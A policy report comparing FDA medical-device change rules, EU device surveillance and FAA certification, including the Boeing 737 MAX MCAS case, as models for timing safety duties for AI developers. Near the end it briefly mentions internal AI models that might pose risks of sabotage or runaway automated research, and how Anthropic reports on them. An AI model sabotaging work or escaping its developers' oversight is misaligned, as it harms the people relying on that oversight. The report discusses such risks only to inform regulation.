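A manufacturer that changes a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. Because a possible effect is enough, the manufacturer can't wait to see whether the change does any harm. Improvements can count too, since software that finds many more fractures is significantly more effective. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the original application.

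The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant, as a developer does under California's act. But the manufacturer must also record changes it considers too small for a submission, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the record. If the device has premarket approval, the manufacturer must also list these changes in periodic reports to the FDA. California's act requires no record of an update that a developer judges minor.

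Among 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, the median wait was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). A company that retrained its software every three months and needed a new 510(k) each time would usually have a second version ready before the FDA had decided on the first.

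### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA proposed a way round this delay in 2019. A manufacturer would describe its future changes when it first applied, together with the tests each change would have to pass, and the FDA would review the plan along with the device. In February 2020 the FDA authorised an AI device with such a plan, according to its 2021 action plan for medical AI. The device was Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. In December 2022 Congress gave these predetermined change control plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the device law.

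Section 360e-4 of the U.S. Code removes the need for a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement if a change is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it later. A device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, new labelling, and a duty to notify people if the changed device does not work as intended.

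FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI software should contain. It has three parts, which the fracture software can illustrate:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The company might plan to retrain the software on newer X-rays and to accept images from two more makes of scanner.
- The modification protocol gives the method for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The company might commit to testing each version on 1,000 X-rays that it did not use in training, and to releasing it only if it finds at least 90% of the fractures.
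- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks. Training on X-rays from one large hospital, for example, might make the software worse at reading images from small clinics.

Under the guidance, developers should never use the test cases during training, and the cases should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. They should also represent the device's intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease.

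A plan can cover changes that staff make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release, reports that in practice manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation and make any later changes in a controlled way.

An authorised plan legally counts as a technological characteristic of the device, so widening the plan changes the device and generally requires a new submission. AI companies, by contrast, can rewrite their safety frameworks without anyone's approval.

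In August 2025, the FDA replaced the guidance with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the three parts and applies to all three routes to market. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the new guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when a change still needs a new submission. Unlike the statute, the new guidance is not binding.

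### A lung scan reader that used its plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before they resort to invasive tests. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2024, together with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software uses version 1.

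*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's test of the change, in which both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 found the disease in 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and version 2 in 37 (44.6%). Among the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly ruled it out in 188 and version 2 in 191.

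The protocol set a "non-inferiority" margin of 10 percentage points, so the company had to be statistically confident that version 2 was less than 10 points worse than version 1 at finding sick patients. The estimated change in the share of sick patients found was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Version 2 passed because the bottom of that range is well above −10, but the range includes zero, so the improvement could be chance. Version 2 also had to meet the original device's targets of finding more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly ruling it out in more than 80% of those without it.

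If the margin were the only requirement, small losses could add up over several updates, as Alder's small gains did. The fixed targets limit how much performance can be lost this way. According to the study, the company must also compare a changed device with the version the FDA originally authorised.

The study is weaker evidence that version 2 works well in hospitals. IMVARIA staff helped write it, and it reuses patients from the original trial, so it does not show how the new version performs on other patients. A test set also becomes less informative if a company reuses it for many updates, because developers learn which designs score well on it. The update met its targets without fixing a known weakness, as both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

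### Changes outside the plan

A plan does not permit every change that might improve a device. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans also exclude changes that add new patient populations, most changes that need new clinical data, and changes that address safety problems or recalls. The last exclusion makes sense because a manufacturer cannot write a test for a fault it has not yet discovered.

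When a change falls outside the plan, the ordinary test applies again. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer has to send the FDA a new submission and wait for a decision. Otherwise, the manufacturer only has to document it. A change that is on the list but fails its tests also falls outside the plan, because the manufacturer did not carry it out as the plan requires.

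Later research found that a version of Fibresolve's classifier also predicts how likely patients with scarred lungs are to die. IMVARIA could not sell it for that purpose under the existing authorisation, however accurate the predictions were, because predicting death is a different intended use from diagnosing a disease. It also could not sell the software for use in children under that authorisation, since the trial included only adults.

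If a manufacturer releases a significant change without authorisation, the law treats the changed device as adulterated and misbranded. The FDA can send a public warning letter, seize the products or ask a court to stop the sales.

### Incident reports, ordered studies and recalls

Duties after release do not depend on whether the device has changed. The FDA's regulation on device reports sets these main deadlines:

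| Who reports | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | 10 working days, to the FDA and the manufacturer |
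| Hospital | Serious injury | 10 working days, to the manufacturer |

The manufacturer's time to report starts when it becomes aware of the event. Its duty to report malfunctions covers near misses. If software that controls a drug pump calculates ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer still has to report the malfunction. California's act, by contrast, covers four kinds of incident, and for three of them a developer has to report only after someone has suffered harm.

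Under section 522 of the device law, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device that is already on sale, even if the concern first appears long after clearance. It can do this for a class II or class III device if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, or if the device is implanted for more than a year, supports life outside a hospital, or is likely to be used by many children. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a study plan and 15 months to start the study. The FDA can generally require up to three years of data.

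Manufacturers start most device recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death. In device law a recall includes repairing a product where it is, so a software patch that corrects a dangerous fault counts as a recall. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 10 working days if it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The FDA then ranks the recall from class I, the most serious, to class III.

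### The European Union's device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, leaves certification to notified bodies, organisations that national governments designate to assess products. The regulation sorts devices into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in class III if a wrong decision could kill someone.

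Every manufacturer must have a post-market surveillance plan. The plan sets out how the company will collect complaints, incident data and published research, and which indicators and thresholds would make it reconsider whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks. The company then reports its findings at intervals that depend on the device's class.

| Class | Report | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
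| I | Post-market surveillance report | When necessary |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years |
| IIb and III | Periodic safety update report | Every year |

A periodic safety update report must give the number of devices sold, an estimate of the number and characteristics of the device's users, and, where practicable, how often they use it. An American incident report contains no such figures. Fifty reported injuries could come from a dangerous product with a thousand users or a very safe one with ten million, and the FDA can't tell which from the reports alone.

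Manufacturers must report most serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in lesser incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. This can reveal a gradual decline in a device's performance that no single incident would show, but only if users notice the errors and report them.

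The regulation uses the term "significant change" mainly for older products. A device certified under the previous EU rules can stay on sale during a transition period, but it loses this protection if its design or intended purpose changes significantly. On the Commission's reading, the AI Act's grace period is more generous, since a provider can keep retraining an older model without losing it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the official guidance on significant changes to devices covers only these older certificates. Manufacturers with newer certificates handle changes through their quality systems, under the supervision of the notified body. For the highest-risk devices, they need the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

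The 2017 regulation has no equivalent of the American change plan, though the AI Act's rule on changes determined in advance will fill part of the gap. *Governing medical AI* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about those changes, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct counterpart in device law. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* describes advance change plans as an emerging approach that EU guidance has begun to discuss. The paper recommends agreeing beforehand on when an update needs new tests or a notified body's involvement, and when a company must return to the previous version.

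### Recalls of AI devices

Evidence on how well the American system works for AI is limited, and most of it comes from public FDA records. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were associated with 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

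The early recalls could mean that the FDA's checks before sale missed faults that better testing would have found, which is plausible because clearance by similarity rarely requires a clinical trial. But the figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the number of AI devices has grown quickly. Almarie and colleagues' count for 2024 suggests that about a sixth of the 950 devices had been on sale for less than a year, so any recall of those devices had to be early. Recall counts also do not measure how many patients a fault harmed or how many faulty devices nobody recalled.

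### Faults that nobody reports

In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that hospitals reported less than 1% of their device problems to the FDA. Congress later required hospitals to report some problems, so the figure is out of date. But a report still depends on someone noticing a problem and connecting it with the device.

Gradual decline in AI software is especially hard to detect. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it because gradual decline is not a reportable event. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners, and its fracture software begins to miss 12% of fractures instead of 8%. Each missed fracture looks like the errors the software has always made, and a radiologist corrects many of them without telling anyone. The hospital would have to compare the software's results with the final diagnoses over several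 months to discover the change.

American officials accept that monitoring after release is a weak point. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since told the agency to report on any new legal powers it needs for this, while others say its existing powers are sufficient.

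### Chains of similar devices

Clearance by similarity can let small differences add up. If device B is similar to A, and C is similar to B, C may still differ a good deal from A, although the FDA has never compared them. For example, if each of five generations of fracture-detection software found 2 percentage points fewer fractures than its predicate, and the FDA accepted each as equivalent, a detection rate that started at 90% would fall to 80%.

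Almarie and colleagues traced the predicates of the 159 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 and identified a main predicate for 155 of them. These predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, so a chain of predicates can lengthen quickly. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 did not use machine learning. The team traced only one step back, so the study can't show whether performance has drifted along any chain. Its data also contain at least one mistake, a table entry that describes Fibresolve as a tool for measuring liver fibrosis.

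Congress partly guarded against this problem when it created change plans. Under section 515C, a company may not use a version changed under a plan as a predicate, and must instead compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. The rule does not prevent ordinary chains of predicates, however, because each newly cleared device can still serve as the predicate for another. The EU's Code of Practice has no comparable rule for its "safe reference models".

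### How many devices have change plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found a plan for 43 of them (5.4%). Almarie and colleagues report a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

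The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Almarie and colleagues attribute 15 plans to radiology devices in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, finds only 34 radiology AI devices with plans in total. Of these, 22 were cleared in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years combined. Almarie and colleagues may have counted any summary that mentioned a plan. The FDA's records are also inconsistent. For nine of the 34 devices, the public database did not match the FDA's summary of the device, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand.

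None of these studies explains why so few companies have plans. Dabek and colleagues refer to "unidentified barriers" and note that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans. A manufacturer may not know at its first application what it will want to change, or may judge most of its updates too small to need a submission. Some companies would have preferred no review. The preprint reports that the FDA refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption for software that helps doctors detect disease, and takes this as a sign that the agency prefers change plans.

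Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public can learn about the 43 plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the plans publicly listed the changes, 83% described the protocol and 72% included an impact assessment. About three-quarters explained how the company would tell users about a change. Most of those relied on new labelling or instructions, and only 18% used release notes. These percentages cover only what the FDA published, so a full plan may contain parts missing from its public summary. The preprint reports that no public summary described continuous monitoring or set a level of performance decline at which the company would have to retrain its software.

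Nobody has yet shown that devices with plans are safer than devices without them. Most of the plans are recent, and studies of them rely on documents rather than patient outcomes. Fibresolve's update shows that a company can use a plan as intended, but it is a single case.

### What depends on a defined use and a defined group of patients

Many of these rules work only because a device has a stated purpose. The FDA can decide whether two devices are equivalent because both are intended to find fractures. A change to the intended use is easy to recognise because the manufacturer has written it down. The tests in a change plan also depend on a stated purpose. IMVARIA could compare two versions of Fibresolve with two percentages because the software answers one question about one kind of patient, and because surgical tissue supported the correct answer for 284 of the 300 patients in the test.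 A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of patients and right answers.

The EU's periodic safety reports also depend on the company knowing roughly how many people use its device and for what, since it can't calculate an injury rate otherwise.

Other rules can work even when a product has no defined purpose. A company can record every change, however small, report malfunctions that nearly caused harm, compare each version with the last one a regulator reviewed, and tell users when something has changed. A regulator can order a study or a recall once it has evidence of danger, although a study still needs a specific question to answer.

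Companies do not always keep to a device's stated purpose. Almarie and colleagues cite a review that found that nearly a fifth of the AI devices on the American market were advertised with abilities missing from their cleared uses. Regulators can at least detect this by comparing the advertisement with the clearance.

The FDA has little experience with software that can answer almost any question. As of June 2026, it did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it had given "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review, to a RecovryAI application that deals directly with patients. Some advocates of a new approach suggest regulating such products less like devices and more like health-care providers.

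## How aviation regulators handle designs that change

An airliner can fly for thirty years, and its manufacturer may keep revising the design for even longer. Boeing obtained approval for the first 737 in 1967 and still sells new versions of it. American aviation law therefore has detailed rules about when a changed design needs fresh approval, and about what manufacturers and airlines must do while the aircraft are in service. According to the official reviews, Boeing largely followed the rules when it sought approval for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, after software pushed their noses down. Boeing had made that software more powerful after assessing its dangers.

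### Three approvals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, the factory and each aircraft separately. *Applicability and definitions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), lists these as design approvals, production approvals and airworthiness certificates. To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that a design meets the FAA's standards. A production certificate lets the company build copies once it has shown that its factory can reliably match the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

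An aircraft built to a sound design can still be dangerous. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators traced the accident to four bolts missing from that aircraft, not to a fault in the approved design. Frontier AI laws have no equivalent of aviation's production and airworthiness certificates, even though companies that host a published model often run altered versions of it.

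### Minor changes, major changes and new designs

The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, so doubtful cases get the stricter treatment. Under the American AI laws, a developer can choose the less strict treatment in such cases.

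A company can use an FAA-accepted method to approve a minor change before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must send the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards, and certify that it has complied. If a different company wants to modify the aircraft, for example to turn an old airliner into a freighter, it applies for a supplemental type certificate. This certificate covers the modification and makes that company responsible for that part of the design.

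Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer must apply for a new certificate instead of using any of these routes if the FAA finds that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation.

Safety standards rise over the decades, so the FAA must also decide which ones a revised design has to meet. Under the "changed product rule", the change and the areas it affects must normally meet the standards in force when the company applies. If a manufacturer puts new engines on an airliner designed in 1990, the engines and the parts of the wing that carry them must meet today's standards, but the unchanged seats can meet the old ones. The company may also use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that meeting the new ones would add little safety or be impractical.

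When the FAA judges whether a change is significant, it must consider all previous relevant design changes. This makes it harder to get a large change through as a series of small ones, as Alder's developer did with its six updates. The FAA's guidance has a section on the cumulative effects of sequential changes (FAA, 2022). A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar test for updating a Model Report.

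FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule's purpose is to evaluate a change and its effect on the product, not to certify the whole product again. This saves a great deal of work, but somebody has to know which areas a change affects.

### Who classifies a change

According to the FAA, a manufacturer that wants to change its own certified design must determine whether the change is major or minor. Unlike an AI developer under the state acts, it has a legal definition to apply and a regulator that can overrule its decision.

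At large manufacturers, employees also do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the agency lets a company's own engineers determine whether a design meets the standards. The company pays these "authorized representatives", but in this role they are supposed to serve the FAA and the public. The FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records.

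The FAA delegates because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of every design. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that investigators found the agency also lacked the expertise and staff to adequately oversee the people it delegated to.

### Duties while aircraft are in service

Manufacturers and airlines must report listed faults even if the design has not changed and nobody has been hurt. The main deadlines in the federal rules are:

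| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Listed failures and defects, such as engine failures or faults that interfere with flight controls | 24 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| Airline | "Service difficulty reports" on listed faults found in flight or during maintenance | 96 hours after the end of the daily reporting period |
| Airline or other operator | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately, to the National Transportation Safety Board |

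Pilots and mechanics can also report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report there within 10 days. These rules produce far more warnings than California's SB 53 does.

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that probably exists or will develop in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This is an order to inspect, repair or operate the aircraft in a certain way, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. An order that requires a repair before the next flight grounds the fleet. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 this way in January 2013, after two battery incidents. If the repair requires a design change, the manufacturer must submit one for approval if the FAA asks, and then give the details to every operator.

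### How MCAS changed

In 2011, American Airlines told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, whose newest model had more efficient engines. Boeing dropped its idea of an entirely new aircraft and decided to put new engines on the 737. One industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The law's change trigger worked at this stage. Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant differences from the previous model, and in July 2012 the agency found that the MAX was a significant change to the product as a whole. Boeing then asked for exceptions. One let it keep older cockpit warnings instead of the modern system that shows pilots which faults to deal with first. Boeing argued that the modern system would have a major effect on training. It wanted pilots of the previous model to be able to fly the MAX without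 simulator sessions.

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, and an aircraft whose nose rises too far can stall, meaning its wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two.

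The first design of MCAS acted only at higher speeds, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at lower speeds and could repeatedly tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had built a more cautious MCAS for a military tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and gave way when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

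Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS failed, but did not repeat the analysis for the stronger version. Engineers had also identified that one faulty sensor could set MCAS off, but left this out of the analysis. Boeing told the FAA about both omissions in December 2018, after the first crash, and maintained that neither broke the rules.

Boeing strengthened MCAS a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, so the change was not an update to an aircraft already in service. The certification formally covered the stronger version, but Boeing's failure analysis described the weaker one. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tests one version of a model and releases a later one, and a duty triggered only by changes after release would not apply.

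Repeating the analysis could still have cleared the stronger MCAS if it kept Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it quickly, in about four seconds according to FAA guidance. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that, because of this assumption, Boeing gave MCAS a less critical safety rating and so avoided more complex assessments. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of telling the FAA.

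### Who knew about the change

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. Their reason, according to their notes, was that describing it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, accepted the plan.

On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Most pilots therefore did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

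A 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted by Courthouse News, found that FAA staff involved in test flights knew that MCAS had been changed to work at low speeds, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not. Boeing says in its defence that it told regulators about the change many times, and that FAA staff saw MCAS work at low speeds in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because telling one office of a regulator about a change does not ensure that the office responsible for the safety assessment hears of it.

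The FAA had originally intended to keep approval of the two main safety analyses covering MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing's authorized representatives in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, the second after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. The FAA issued the type certificate two months later.

### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted movement of the stabiliser but did not mention MCAS by name.

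In December, FAA staff estimated that even with the directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet unless Boeing repaired MCAS. The estimate used the forecast at the time of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

By a rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2%, which helps explain how officials could accept such an alarming estimate. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). About 350 aircraft would together fly roughly 200 such years in the seven months until July.

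That figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the same calculation would give a chance of about 20%. By then, two crews had faced the fault in flight. One was the crew of flight 610. The other had flown the same aircraft a day earlier and recovered after a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them which switches to turn off.

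On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Regulators elsewhere grounded the MAX before the FAA, which did so by emergency order on 13 March. A later review by the inspector general found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overridden its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The review also found that the guidance for such risk estimates was about a decade old and that numerical data on human behaviour was lacking.

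Outsiders have struggled to check the 2018 estimate. The Columbian reports that the FAA would not share the underlying data with a National Academies committee that Congress had asked to review the method.

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in the United States from November 2020, after ordering new software that compares both sensors and normally acts only once per event. The tests of that repair are in dispute. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

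### What the reviews found

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, but that gaps in it led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The report adds that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An FAA review in early 2019, which the agency never finalised, also found no breach of the rules.

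A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the changed product rule and found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how changes add up, how they interact with the rest of the aircraft, or how pilots cope with them. The panel also found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider role of MCAS. It believed that FAA engineers would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details.

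The reviews show that a manufacturer could comply with most of the formal process and still put an unsafe aircraft into service, because the process did not force it to reassess MCAS when MCAS changed. They do not clear Boeing, which admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecuted, in 2022.

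### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA details and a safety assessment of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, even if the FAA has delegated the checking. They must also disclose later changes to the design or analysis that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must set several points during certification at which it considers whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. These provisions directly address the MCAS failure, because the duty arises when the design changes instead of at final approval.

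Another provision stops the FAA from delegating certain critical safety assessments until it has checked their assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers still do much of the checking, but the agency must also approve the individual employees they pick to act on its behalf.

The act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which many airlines already had to have. These are procedures for finding hazards, reducing the risks, checking that the measures work, training staff, and encouraging them to report problems. In April 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product, and gave existing holders about three years to comply. Under the rule, a company must analyse the risks whenever it introduces a new system or revises an existing one, whether or not the FAA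 has to approve the change.

A safety management system depends on the staff who use it. Boeing had adopted one voluntarily before the rule. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported a gap between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. The experts had begun work before an exit panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft that January.

### How well reporting works in ordinary years

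No American passenger airline had a crash with heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to this record, so it is unclear how much is due to reporting. Regulators learn from deaths as well as near misses, as both MAX crashes show.

Reporting works largely because aircraft of one type share a design. A cracked part in one aircraft is evidence about thousands of others, and the FAA can order inspections of the others for the same crack. Copies of an AI model are even more alike because they have the same weights, and a developer that hosts its own model can repair every copy at once. However, a crack is easier to recognise than a harmful answer, and the copies may run with different prompts and tools.

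Regulating designs that change also depends on being able to trace parts. Investigators traced the Lion Air sensor to a different 737 and to a Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor in 2017. The FAA found that the workshop had failed to complete and keep required records for almost ten years, and revoked its certificate.

Missing records can hide a fault from the people who need to know about it. The captain who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before the crash logged several warnings. But he did not record that his crew had switched off the stabiliser's electrical power to regain control, so the next crew lacked the most useful clue. Boeing had no record that workers had removed the Alaska Airlines exit panel in the factory, so nobody checked that its bolts were back in place.

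Finally, the regulator has to act on the reports it gets. In 2023, a device meant to protect the MAX's engines after a bird strike twice filled aircraft with smoke. FAA staff disagreed about how to respond, and the inspector general later urged the agency to do more about the risk, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

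## Other ways to time safety duties for AI

Aircraft makers have duties that start with a new design, a change, a fault or a date, so no single trigger has to cover every problem. Lawmakers could time AI safety duties in a similar way, using not only release but also fixed dates, plans agreed in advance for changing a model, thresholds for computing power or model ability, the start of training, or continuous oversight. AI companies have tried parts of most of these approaches, mainly under rules they wrote themselves.

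### Reports on fixed dates

Greenblatt thinks a deadline at release makes companies rush their safety work, so he would prefer a report every quarter. A company can't avoid a quarterly deadline by calling a model experimental or an update minor. He also suggests requiring the next quarterly report to cover an unreleased model if it is clearly more capable than anything on sale and staff have used it for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, lawmakers could exempt models below some level of ability and let companies wait a few months before disclosing the rest.

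Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this in practice. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has decided that the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report describes the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to start using such internal models between reports still seem reasonable.

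Each report can be published up to 30 days after its coverage date, and the next one follows six months later, so a change made the day after the coverage date could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic therefore also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days for internal models start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when staff start using the model, so a slow assessment delays disclosure.

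Outsiders can easily check whether a report arrives on time, but not whether it is right. The policy requires outside review in only two cases: when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has blacked out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review. About once a year, another organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were correct.

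In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether it has. The person who led the policy's rewrite disagrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He supports the Risk Reports and the move towards outside review, and is glad to drop older requirements that he felt were distorting the company's safety work.

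A fixed date can also rush testers. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The extra days let staff draw out the model's abilities better, and the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This is one small case, but it weakens Greenblatt's argument for quarterly reports. His proposal still has the advantage that a company loses much less by postponing a report than a launch.

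### A change plan for Alder

A change plan would let Alder's developer make certain changes without a new full assessment, as the FDA lets some device makers retrain their software. The duty would start when the developer wants to change something, and the plan would already state what the developer must do. In this invented example, the developer agrees on the plan when it completes its full assessment before day 90.

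| Kind of change | Allowed after a short test | Needs a new full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Up to 10^24 operations in total since the last full assessment | Anything more |
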